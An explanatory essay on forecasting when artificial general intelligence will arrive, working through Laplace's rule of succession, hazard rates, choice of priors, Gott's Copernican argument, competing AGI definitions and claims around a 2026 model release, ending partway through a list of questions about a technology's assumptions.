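# Laplace's rule and changing hazard rates in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

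## Forecasting when something will first happen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth College in 1956, and building AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. Forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive by surveying experts, listing the remaining obstacles, or extending trends in what AI systems can do. Some forecasts set nearly all of that aside and start from the fact that researchers have tried for decades and have not yet succeeded.

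In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and is told once a year how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether AGI exists. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year, and starts with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that assumes every trial had the same unknown chance of success. That assumption looks doubtful for AI, because the field's staff and computing power have grown so much that a year of work in 2026 seems more likely to succeed than one in 1966. Working out whether this difference brings the forecast date nearer, and by how much, requires a few terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for something to happen,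 such as a death or a mechanical failure.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

A milestone is a technological achievement whose first arrival someone wants to forecast. Its hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives at time t, given that it has not arrived before. Because of this condition, the hazard rate can be high at a time when the event is unlikely overall. For example, few people die at the age of 105, because few live that long, but the hazard of death at that age is very high.

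The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that the milestone has still not arrived by time t. (The word comes from medicine. Here the thing that "survives" is the world without the invention.) To get from the hazard to the survival probability, add up the hazard over the whole period. The total is the cumulative hazard, H(t), which on a graph is the area under the hazard curve, and

$$S(t) = \exp(-H(t)), \qquad H(t) = \int_0^t h(u)\,du.$$

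The exponential appears because each short interval removes a fraction of the remaining probability. Over an interval of length dt, the survival probability S(t) is multiplied by 1 − h(t)dt, and the product of many such factors is exp(−H(t)). The probability that the milestone has arrived by time t is 1 − S(t).

If the hazard is a constant 2% a year for ten years, the cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, the survival probability is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, and the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives within the ten years is 18%. If the hazard instead rises linearly from 1% a year at the start to 10% a year at the end, it averages 5.5% a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.55, the survival probability is 0.58, and the chance of arrival is 42%.

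| Years from now | Chance of arrival, constant 2% a year | Chance of arrival, rising from 1% to 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 18% | 42% |

For the first two years, the constant hazard gives the higher chance of arrival because the rising hazard starts lower. After that, the rising hazard gives the higher chance, and the gap grows quickly. If both patterns continue past the tenth year, the chance of arrival reaches one half after about 35 years with the constant hazard and a little over 11 years with the rising one.

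Statisticians call a hazard that stays the same over time stationary and one that changes non-stationary. The probability that an event happens within a given period depends only on the area under the hazard curve, so a rising hazard doesn't always mean an earlier date. A constant 5.5% a year would give the same 42% over ten years as the climb from 1% to 10%. A hazard that climbs from zero to 3% a year gives only 14%, less than a constant 2% would give. Someone who argues that the field is improving, and that AGI must therefore be closer than the constant-rate forecast implies, still has to say how high the hazard was to begin with.

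### Why a first arrival is hard to forecast

Forecasters have to infer a hazard rate because they can't measure it directly. For repeated events, they can infer it from past occurrences. If a geological fault has ruptured ten times in the last thousand years, a seismologist can estimate the average rate of earthquakes there at about 1% a year, check whether the gaps between them are regular or bunched, and improve the estimate after the next one. For a first occurrence, the number of past occurrences stays at zero until the event happens, and by then the forecast is no longer useful.

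Years of failure provide only limited evidence about the hazard rate. Davidson counts 64 of them between 1956 and 2020. If the hazard had been 5% in each of those years, the probability of 64 straight failures would have been about 4%, so the record is strong evidence against 5%. The probability rises to 53% with a hazard of 1%, and to 94% with a hazard of 0.1%. The record therefore barely distinguishes between those two rates, even though one implies a typical wait of decades and the other a wait of centuries. We also can't tell from the record how the hazard has changed over time, because a hazard that was near zero until 2015 and then rose sharply would have left much the same record as a low constant one.

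The underlying hazard is the rate assumed to hold in the world, while the forecaster's hazard is the rate someone should state after averaging over their uncertainty about the underlying one. Davidson says explicitly that the probabilities in his report are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Suppose a forecaster thinks the underlying hazard is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. The forecaster's hazard today is the average, 3%. After twenty years without success, the 5% hypothesis is less likely, so the average falls to about 2.2%. A forecaster's hazard can therefore fall while the underlying hazard stays flat, or even while it rises.

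### What counts as AGI

Forecasting when a milestone will first be reached assumes that someone can recognise it when it arrives. That was easy for a crewed Moon landing, but for AGI it depends on the definition, and the definitions in use differ in ways that could move the date by years.

Davidson defines artificial general intelligence as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. The definition demands a wide range of abilities, and it has a price condition that many other definitions lack. A system that matched a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would not qualify. The definition is more lenient in letting the abilities be spread across several programs.

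OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This is less demanding than Davidson's definition in that it requires "most" work rather than "virtually any" and has no condition about cost. It is more demanding in that systems must outperform humans rather than match them, and economically valuable work includes plumbing and nursing as well as desk work. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that which work counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, a system could start or stop meeting the definition without itself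 changing.

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a commercial reason to want a firmer definition of AGI. Under their partnership, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so a vague definition was a legal problem. Willison traces how the companies handled it. According to documents reported in December 2024, they had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This threshold is measurable, but it measures sales as much as intelligence. Under the terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until it did. In April 2026 the companies removed the AGI trigger altogether, and payments would now run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

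### Ability in degrees, and a rule that needs a yes or no

Rules of succession take as input a sequence of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson's framework treats the development of AGI as such a sequence. The calculation counts a near success as a failure.

AI ability comes in degrees. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, split general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and scored AI models across them. Fortune (2026) reports that the best system the team tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, scored 57%. Under a succession rule, GPT-5 counts as a failure, just as a 1960s program that could do almost nothing does. The rule leaves out the difference in ability between them, which forecasts that extend measured trends are largely meant to take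 into account.

A single scale may be too simple. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything. On this view, AGI arrived when machines acquired language, and Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that it was already here. The choice of definition therefore changes the data fed into Laplace's rule, even though the history is the same. A forecaster who accepts this definition dates the first success to a few years ago, while one who uses Davidson's may still be counting failures.

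### The dispute over "not yet"

Until recently this was mostly a philosophical worry, because hardly anyone with a stake in the matter said that AGI existed, but in September 2026 several people did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) notes that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre.

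In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would arrive in two to three years. Earlier that year, he had predicted three to five. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported his forecasts and definition in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

Others reject the claim that AGI is here. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, replied to Huang that the announcement came with "no evidence and no definitions", quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus is right at least about the definitions, since AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found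 that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no generally accepted test exists.

Astra's results are strong enough that whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra also produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified the solution. AGI Society cautions that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. That is a fair objection to Huang's claim, but it has less force under Davidson's definition, which allows several programs. The answer under Davidson's definition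 is still "not yet" because of the phrase "virtually any". The uneven scores and Walsh's expectation both suggest that AI systems do not meet that requirement, but this evidence is indirect, because a score of 41.4% does not by itself show that a human would do better.

A forecaster facing this dispute should choose a testable definition before calculating anything. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed one that treats success on at least eight of ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. The forecaster should also specify the test conditions, because they can change the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.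 With a pass mark of 80%, the choice of set-up would have determined whether Astra passed.

Once a system meets the settled definition, the milestone has been reached, and anyone who wants to forecast something harder needs to name a new milestone and work out which past failures are relevant to it. Sometimes the definition is clear but forecasters don't know whether any system meets it, for instance because nobody has run the full test on a company's unreleased models. They can then put a probability on the milestone having already been reached. With a 10% chance that it has, and a hazard of 2% a year if it has not, the probability that it will have been reached within ten years is 26% instead of 18%.

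The forecaster must not change the definition of AGI after seeing the results. Musser notes that AI researchers used to redraw the line between human and machine after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, and that AI companies now have an interest in erasing it. Either change distorts the count. If the definition becomes stricter whenever a system meets it, the record will contain only failures however fast the field improves, and a succession rule applied to that record will wrongly suggest that AGI is far away.

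## Calculating an arrival date with Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used his rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. The simplest method, dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days, gives 100% after only three mornings. The same method gives AGI no chance of ever arriving, because there have been zero successes in 70 years.

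Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and initially assumed that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. A value between 0 and 0.01 is then as probable as one between 0.50 and 0.51. Statisticians call a distribution held before seeing the evidence a prior, and this one is the uniform prior. After each trial, the forecaster multiplies the weight on each value of p by the probability of the observed result under that value, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

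### From a uniform prior to a formula

For a milestone that has never arrived, every observation is a failure. If the chance of success per trial is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over the uniform prior gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This is the probability, judged before the first trial, that the first n trials all fail. By the same formula, the probability that the first n + m trials all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that the next m trials fail, given that n have failed already:

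$$P(m \text{ more failures} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). The same method gives the general form of the rule, in which the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Laplace took 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and gave the next sunrise a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215, in the translation that Gleeson quotes in an article for the programming site freeCodeCamp. He added that even this figure was too low for anyone who understood why the sun rises.

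The formula gives the fraction of successes after one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added to the record. Davidson calls these virtual observations and credits the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They keep the estimate from reaching 0 or 1, and in the sunrise case nearly two million real sunrises make them irrelevant. For AGI, the virtual success stays relevant because the record contains no real successes. The chance for next year is 1/(n + 2), and the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

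A different prior can therefore change the forecast substantially. The main alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is equivalent to adding half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. It puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, which fits the view that many events are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. After n failures, the next trial's chance of success under this prior is 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure.

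### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial. After 64 failures to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2021. The probability that all of the next 16 years, to the end of 2036, also fail is 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance over the same 16 years is 11%.

Six of those 16 years have now passed. A forecaster who uses Davidson's definition and counts 2026 as another failure has n = 70, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is

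$$1 - \frac{71}{81} = 12.3\%.$$

The Jeffreys prior gives 6.4%. Most of the fall from 20% to 12.3% comes from having less time left before 2036. The six extra failures have lowered the chance for a single year only from 1/66 to 1/72. A new 16-year period starting now would have an 18% chance of including the arrival of AGI, compared with 20% for the one that started in 2021.

| AGI by the end of | Forecast made at the end of 2020 | Forecast made at the end of 2026 |
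|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 20% | 12% |
| 2050 | 32% | 25% |
| 2100 | 55% | 51% |
| 2200 | 73% | 71% |

A forecaster can turn this into a single date by finding the year by which the chance of AGI reaches one half. That happens when m = n + 1, or after about as many more years as the search has already lasted. In 2020 the halfway date was 2085, and it is now 2097. Each year without AGI moves the date two years later, one because the forecast starts a year later and one because another year without success makes the forecaster slightly more pessimistic.

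Laplace's rule gives no average arrival date, because the chance of a very long wait falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. There is a 10% chance of waiting more than 639 years from now. These long waits come from very small values of p, which the failures make relatively more likely. The forecaster's hazard falls for the same reason. If the underlying hazard is rising, as many people would say of AI, the calculation can't reflect that.

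### Even odds in the first year

The rule's forecast for 1956 looks much worse than its forecast for today. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives in the first year of trying and a 91% chance that it arrives within ten. Davidson rejects these figures because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The Jeffreys prior hardly helps, since it also gives 50% for the first year, and 82% for the first ten. Even the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who were optimistic, did not forecast even odds of matching all of human intelligence within a year. They proposed that ten people work together for two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language.

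Davidson argues that this mistake inflates today's forecast as well as those made in the 1950s, because a lower starting probability would also lower the chance of AGI by 2036. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. But someone in 1956 already had a reason for doubt, because projects of this kind tend to take a long time. Laplace gave a similar warning in his remark about the sunrise, since his rule is meant for people who know only the past record.

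The record is also a reason to doubt the uniform prior. In 1956, before the first trial, that prior would have given a run of 70 failures a probability of only 1/71, or 1.4%.

Lowering the starting probability risks counting the same evidence twice. This happens if a forecaster lowers it because seventy years of failure suggest that AGI is hard, and then updates on those same seventy years. A lower starting probability is legitimate only if it rests on what someone could have known at the start. I think it can for AGI, because a machine able to do nearly all human labour would have looked like an extraordinarily ambitious goal in 1956 too.

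### Years, months or decades

Davidson also objects to treating each year as a trial. A year isn't a natural unit for AI research, yet the forecast for the early period depends heavily on that choice. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI within the first ten years of effort is 83% instead of 91%. With monthly trials, it is 99%. After 70 years without success, the forecast for the next ten years depends much less on the trial length.

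| Length of one trial | Chance in the first ten years of trying | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 without success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |

The early answers differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is. A forecaster who claims to know nothing, and so treats every possible monthly probability of success as equally likely, implicitly assumes a 12/13, or 92%, chance of success within the first year. A forecaster who also claims to know nothing but does the same with yearly probabilities assumes a 50% chance.

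Davidson finds that changing the unit of time makes a negligible difference as long as more than five trials have already failed and more than five remain before the forecast date. The choice between months and years therefore matters little for AGI in 2026. The forecast's dependence on the unit still points to a problem with the prior, and it can seriously distort the result when the record is short.

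### A version with no unit

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) use two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, to show that the rule's answer depends on the length chosen for a trial. Ada and Byron have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake, and they want to estimate the chance of another ten quiet years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they started with different priors. Before looking at any data, Ada's prior gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron's gave it 1/11.

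If the seismologists divide the decade into N trials, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which gets closer to 1/2 as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil propose using this limit, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. In general, suppose that T years have passed without a success, and divide them into N equal trials. A further t years then contain Nt/T trials, and Laplace's rule gives the probability that all of them fail as

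$$\frac{N+1}{N + Nt/T + 1} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{1+t/T} \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two periods, so it gives the same answer whether they are measured in days, years or centuries. For AGI, with T = 70 and t = 10, the probability of no success is 1/(1 + 1/7) = 7/8, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.5%. The chance reaches 50% after 70 years, in 2096.

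In survival analysis terms, the forecaster's hazard under this rule is 1/(T + t). It starts at 1/70, or 1.4% a year, and would halve after another 70 years without AGI. The cumulative hazard H over the next t years is ln(1 + t/T), and exp(−H) gives the formula above.

In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had already used a curve of this type, called a Pareto distribution, citing Laplace's rule as one reason. They were forecasting a milestone earlier than AGI itself, when researchers would begin to "taxi", meaning that the field would have a clear path to AGI.

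### What the continuous version leaves unrepaired

Sevilla and Erdil first assumed that events arrive at a constant unknown rate λ and looked for a prior on λ that stays the same when the unit of time changes. The only such prior is proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, it gives the probability of no event in the next t years as (1 + t/T)⁻ˢ. AGI has not yet been developed, so S = 0 and this probability is 1 for every t, which implies that AGI will never arrive. To avoid this, they added one virtual success, which produces the same formula as the limit of Laplace's rule.

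Adding the virtual success is equivalent to replacing the 1/λ prior with a flat one, in which every rate is equally likely, however high. This removes the dependence on units but makes the excessive early optimism worse. After one year of failure (T = 1), the formula gives a 91% chance of success in the next ten years. As T shrinks towards zero, the probability of success in any given period approaches 100%.

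Sevilla and Erdil concede that their version will be too aggressive wherever the virtual success makes Laplace's rule too aggressive, and that it offers poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it when the forecast period is much longer than the observation period. They consider the rule safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the prior. Whether 70 years is long enough for AGI depends on how long one should have expected the project to take.

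The choice of prior matters less as events accumulate, which can't happen with a first arrival. For example, Sevilla and Erdil use the last 14 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, going back to 1906, to estimate the probability of another before 2030. Their scale-invariant method gives 55.6%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%. With only the last three earthquakes, the scale-invariant method gives 62.2%, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%.

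### Gott's argument from a random moment

The same formula appears in an argument that seems to require no prior. In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If it did, the Wall would last between a third of its current age and three times that age, or between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The physicist Carlton Caves retells the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), a critique of the method.

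The general formula follows from assuming that an observer arrives at a random point in something's total duration. The fraction of the duration that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The future lasts at least Y times as long as the past if that fraction is no more than 1/(1 + Y), which has probability 1/(1 + Y). For AGI, the duration is the period of trying without success, which began in 1956 and will end when AGI arrives. Setting Y = t/T gives 1/(1 + t/T), the same formula as in Sevilla and Erdil. They note that adding a virtual success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any point in time.

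Gott usually states his predictions with 95% confidence, which puts the remaining time between 1/39 and 39 times the time already elapsed. For AGI, that gives an arrival date between late 2028 and about the year 4756. This range is very likely to be right, but only because it is too wide to be of much use.

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests. The best covers the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. By July 2003, the 95% range had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided.

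In *Predicting future duration from present age*, a simpler restatement of the earlier critique of the same title, Caves (2008) accepts that the formula works for samples like this one. About half the members of a large group chosen without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives. But a particular member of known age doesn't necessarily have an even chance of doubling that age. Caves had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered Gott two-to-one odds on a $1,000 bet that the dog would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Gott answers that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, so the formula shouldn't be applied to them alone.

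This dispute matters for AGI because the age of the search is known. Caves shows that once an observer knows the age, the randomness of the moment of observation no longer affects the calculation. The forecast then depends only on the forecaster's prior over total durations, excluding those shorter than the known age. If S(x) is the probability, judged at the start, that the search lasts at least x years, then the probability that it lasts at least another t years after the first T is S(T + t)/S(T). This equals Gott's 1/(1 + t/T) only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, which corresponds to a prior density proportional to 1/x² over the total duration.

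So the assumption that we observe at a random moment provides no independent support for the continuous rule. The two agree because they contain the same prior, which Caves regards as reasonable only when the forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale. Gott replies that he uses a vague prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks none exists. He also accepts that the formula has limits, and wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since guests are invited to see the beginning and don't arrive at a random moment.

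One of Caves's examples has the same form as the AGI problem. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series since 1908, and Gott's formula gave them an even chance of going another 99 years or so without a title. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the Cubs would have only a 3.5% chance of going another 99 years without winning. Here a little outside knowledge brings the expected date much nearer, whereas Davidson's knowledge about ambitious research projects moves it further away. A forecaster who knows only the length of the wait so far can't tell whether outside knowledge would move the date nearer or further away.

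### Observers who are not spread evenly

Someone who accepts Gott's reasoning might still doubt that a forecaster is equally likely to ask the question in any year between 1956 and the arrival of AGI. Very few people wondered about the date of AGI in 1960, and a great many do now. If the number keeps growing, most people who ever ask will do so near the end of the period.

Suppose the total number of people who have ever asked doubles every ten years. Then half of everyone who asks before AGI arrives will ask in the last ten years before it, so a person drawn at random from that group has a 50% chance of waiting ten years or less. The median wait falls from 70 years to ten, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 12.5% to 50%. If the total doubled every five years, that chance would be 75%.

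These figures are too sensitive to who counts as an observer to be much use as forecasts. The numbers of AI researchers, professional forecasters and newspaper readers, for example, have presumably grown at different rates. Caves's criticism also applies to the figures. The number of people asking in 2026 is the same whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2130, so being one of them doesn't favour the earlier date. Growth in the number of people working on AI could still bring AGI closer, but that would be because more people are trying to build it, regardless of when someone asks.

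## Checking whether the rule's assumptions fit a technology

If growing staff and better tools make a year of AI research more likely to succeed than it used to be, at least one assumption of Laplace's rule must be wrong for AI. One objection is that the rule treats events as independent, whereas technology builds on earlier technology. This objection combines several assumptions, not all of which are doubtful. In a discussion of Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's framework, a critic called a constant chance of success "not at all reasonable" for the whole span of attempts at an invention. Another participant asked whether the problem was treating AGI as a series of trials at all, or giving every trial the same chance. Assuming a constant chance is much harder to defend than treating AGI as a series of trials.

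### Independence and order

Laplace's rule assumes independent trials, as Zabell (1989) notes in *The Rule of Succession*, but they are independent only for a given value of p, the chance of success in each trial. Someone who knew that the chance of AGI was exactly 1% a year would learn nothing about next year from this year's failure. A forecaster who doesn't know p does learn something, because each failure is a sign that p is low. Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance that the first trial fails, and a 2/3 chance that the second fails if the first did, so the chance of two failures is 1/3. It would be 1/4 if the trials were independent with even odds.

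The doubtful assumption is that p was the same in 1957 as in 2026. Nobody can observe p, so it helps to restate the assumption in terms of outcomes. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if the probability of a pattern depends on how many successes and failures it contains, but not on their order. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the pattern success, failure, success, success has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, and so does any other arrangement of three successes and one failure. The English logician W. E. Johnson introduced this condition in 1924. In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a sequence that could continue forever, treating the order as irrelevant is equivalent to assuming a fixed but unknown p with some prior over it.

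Critics of Laplace long asked whether events in nature resemble draws from an urn. According to Zabell, Johnson answered that they do to the extent that we judge them exchangeable. A forecaster can apply this test to AI by imagining that exactly one of the seventy years from 1957 to 2026 contained a success, and asking whether that year is as likely to be 1957 as 2026. Hardly anyone would say it is, and Davidson himself writes that AGI was more likely to happen in 1970 than in 1957, because the earliest researchers had no time to complete the necessary steps.

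De Finetti's result applies only to endless sequences. Suppose researchers have a list of 100 approaches, know that exactly one works, and try one a year in random order. The order of outcomes is still irrelevant, but after 70 failures the next attempt has a 1/30 chance of success, up from 1/100 at the start. If they instead think that every number of working approaches from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the chance after 70 failures is 1/72, as in Laplace's rule. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived this finite version in 1799. So failures can raise the chance of success when they use up a list of known length that certainly contains a solution, but AI researchers have no such list.

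### Why the forecaster's hazard falls

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the following year has fallen from 1/2 in 1956 to 1/72 now, even though the rule assumes a constant underlying hazard. The yearly success rate among a group's unfinished projects can also fall while each project's chance of success stays constant. This would happen if 1,000 projects started in the same year, half with a 10% chance of success each year and half with a 1% chance.

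| Years since the start | 10% projects still unfinished | 1% projects still unfinished | Average chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 295 | 475 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 174 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 61 | 409 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 7 | 334 | 1.2% |

The average annual chance of success among unfinished projects falls because the easier projects tend to finish early, leaving the harder ones. It can fall even while every project's chance is rising. If each project's chance grew by 2% of its value every year, it would be almost 50% higher after twenty years, but the average among unfinished projects would still fall from 5.5% to 2.7%.

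For AGI there is only one milestone, and the mixture consists of the forecaster's hypotheses about it, but the arithmetic is the same. In continuous time, if the underlying hazard is a constant λ, the forecaster's hazard h(t) is the average of λ over the hypotheses, weighted by their probability given that nothing has arrived by time t, and

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\mathrm{Var}(\lambda \mid \text{no arrival by } t).$$

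The variance measures how far apart the remaining hypotheses are. It is positive as long as any uncertainty about λ remains, so the forecaster's hazard keeps falling until that uncertainty is gone. With even odds on λ being 10% or 1% a year, the forecaster's hazard initially falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

Frank Proschan found this effect in 1963 in failure records for the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft, as Lindqvist (2006) recounts in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*. In the pooled records, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run since its last failure, which is odd for machines that wear out. The records of the individual planes showed no significant trend. Proschan concluded that each plane had its own constant rate and that pooling them had produced the decline. If all the planes had shared one constant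 rate, the probability of a pooled pattern that strong would have been only 0.7%. Lindqvist later fit a model to the same data and confirmed that the planes differed, but also found a slight trend toward more frequent failures as the planes aged.

Research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has run into the same difficulty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. Agents then did better on long tasks than this model predicts, and Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard falls during a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that data on many different tasks can't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard,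 would produce a similar curve. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Labour economists face the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in the next month. This may be because long unemployment harms their prospects, or because the most employable people find jobs first. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) states that observed job-finding rates alone can't separate the two explanations, so it also uses data on how much notice workers had before their layoff.

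### What an unbroken run of failures can reveal

A forecaster has even less data on AGI than Proschan had on his subject, because there is only one sequence and it contains no events. The probability of a record with no events is the survival probability, exp(−H), where H is the area under the hazard curve. Seventy years without AGI are therefore evidence about that area but not about the shape of the curve. The four histories below all have an area of 0.7, so the record has the same probability under each, exp(−0.7), or about 50%.

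| Underlying hazard from 1957 to 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if the pattern continues |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 2% a year to zero, then stays there | 0% |
| Constant at 1% a year | 10% |
| Rises steadily from zero to 2% a year | 19% |
| Zero until the end of 2016, then 7% a year | 50% |

A forecaster who considered these four histories equally likely in 1956 would still consider them equally likely today, and would give AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2036. The record is evidence only against histories with a larger area, so anyone who prefers the rising hazard to the constant one needs a reason other than the record.

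Statistical tests for a trend can't provide that reason when no events have occurred. One standard test, also named after Laplace, adds up the times of events and checks whether they fall unusually early or late in the period, so it needs events to work. Tests of exchangeability have the same problem, because seventy failures look the same in any order. By contrast, *Testing exchangeability* (2021) considers a sequence of 5,000 trials with a 10% chance of success followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. That sequence contains thousands of successes, and their concentration in the second half is strong evidence that the chance has changed.

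Forecasters could get some of the missing evidence from several comparable milestones if they knew when work on each began and when it succeeded. Mathematical conjectures are one possible set, because mathematicians often record when each was proposed and when it was proved. A falling hazard across such a set would be ambiguous, for the same reason as in the 1,000 projects. Lindqvist notes that analysts can separate differences between systems from other effects if they observe several events for each system, but a technology arrives for the first time only once. A rising hazard would be more informative. No mixture of constant hazards can produce one, so it would mean that the chance of success had risen for at least some of the milestones.

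### Four questions about a technology

A forecaster who is considering Laplace's rule for a particular technology can check the assumption of a constant chance with a few questions.

- Would the sixtieth attempt resemble the first? Sixty tickets in identical lotteries would. A year of AI research in 2016 had little in common with one in 1957.
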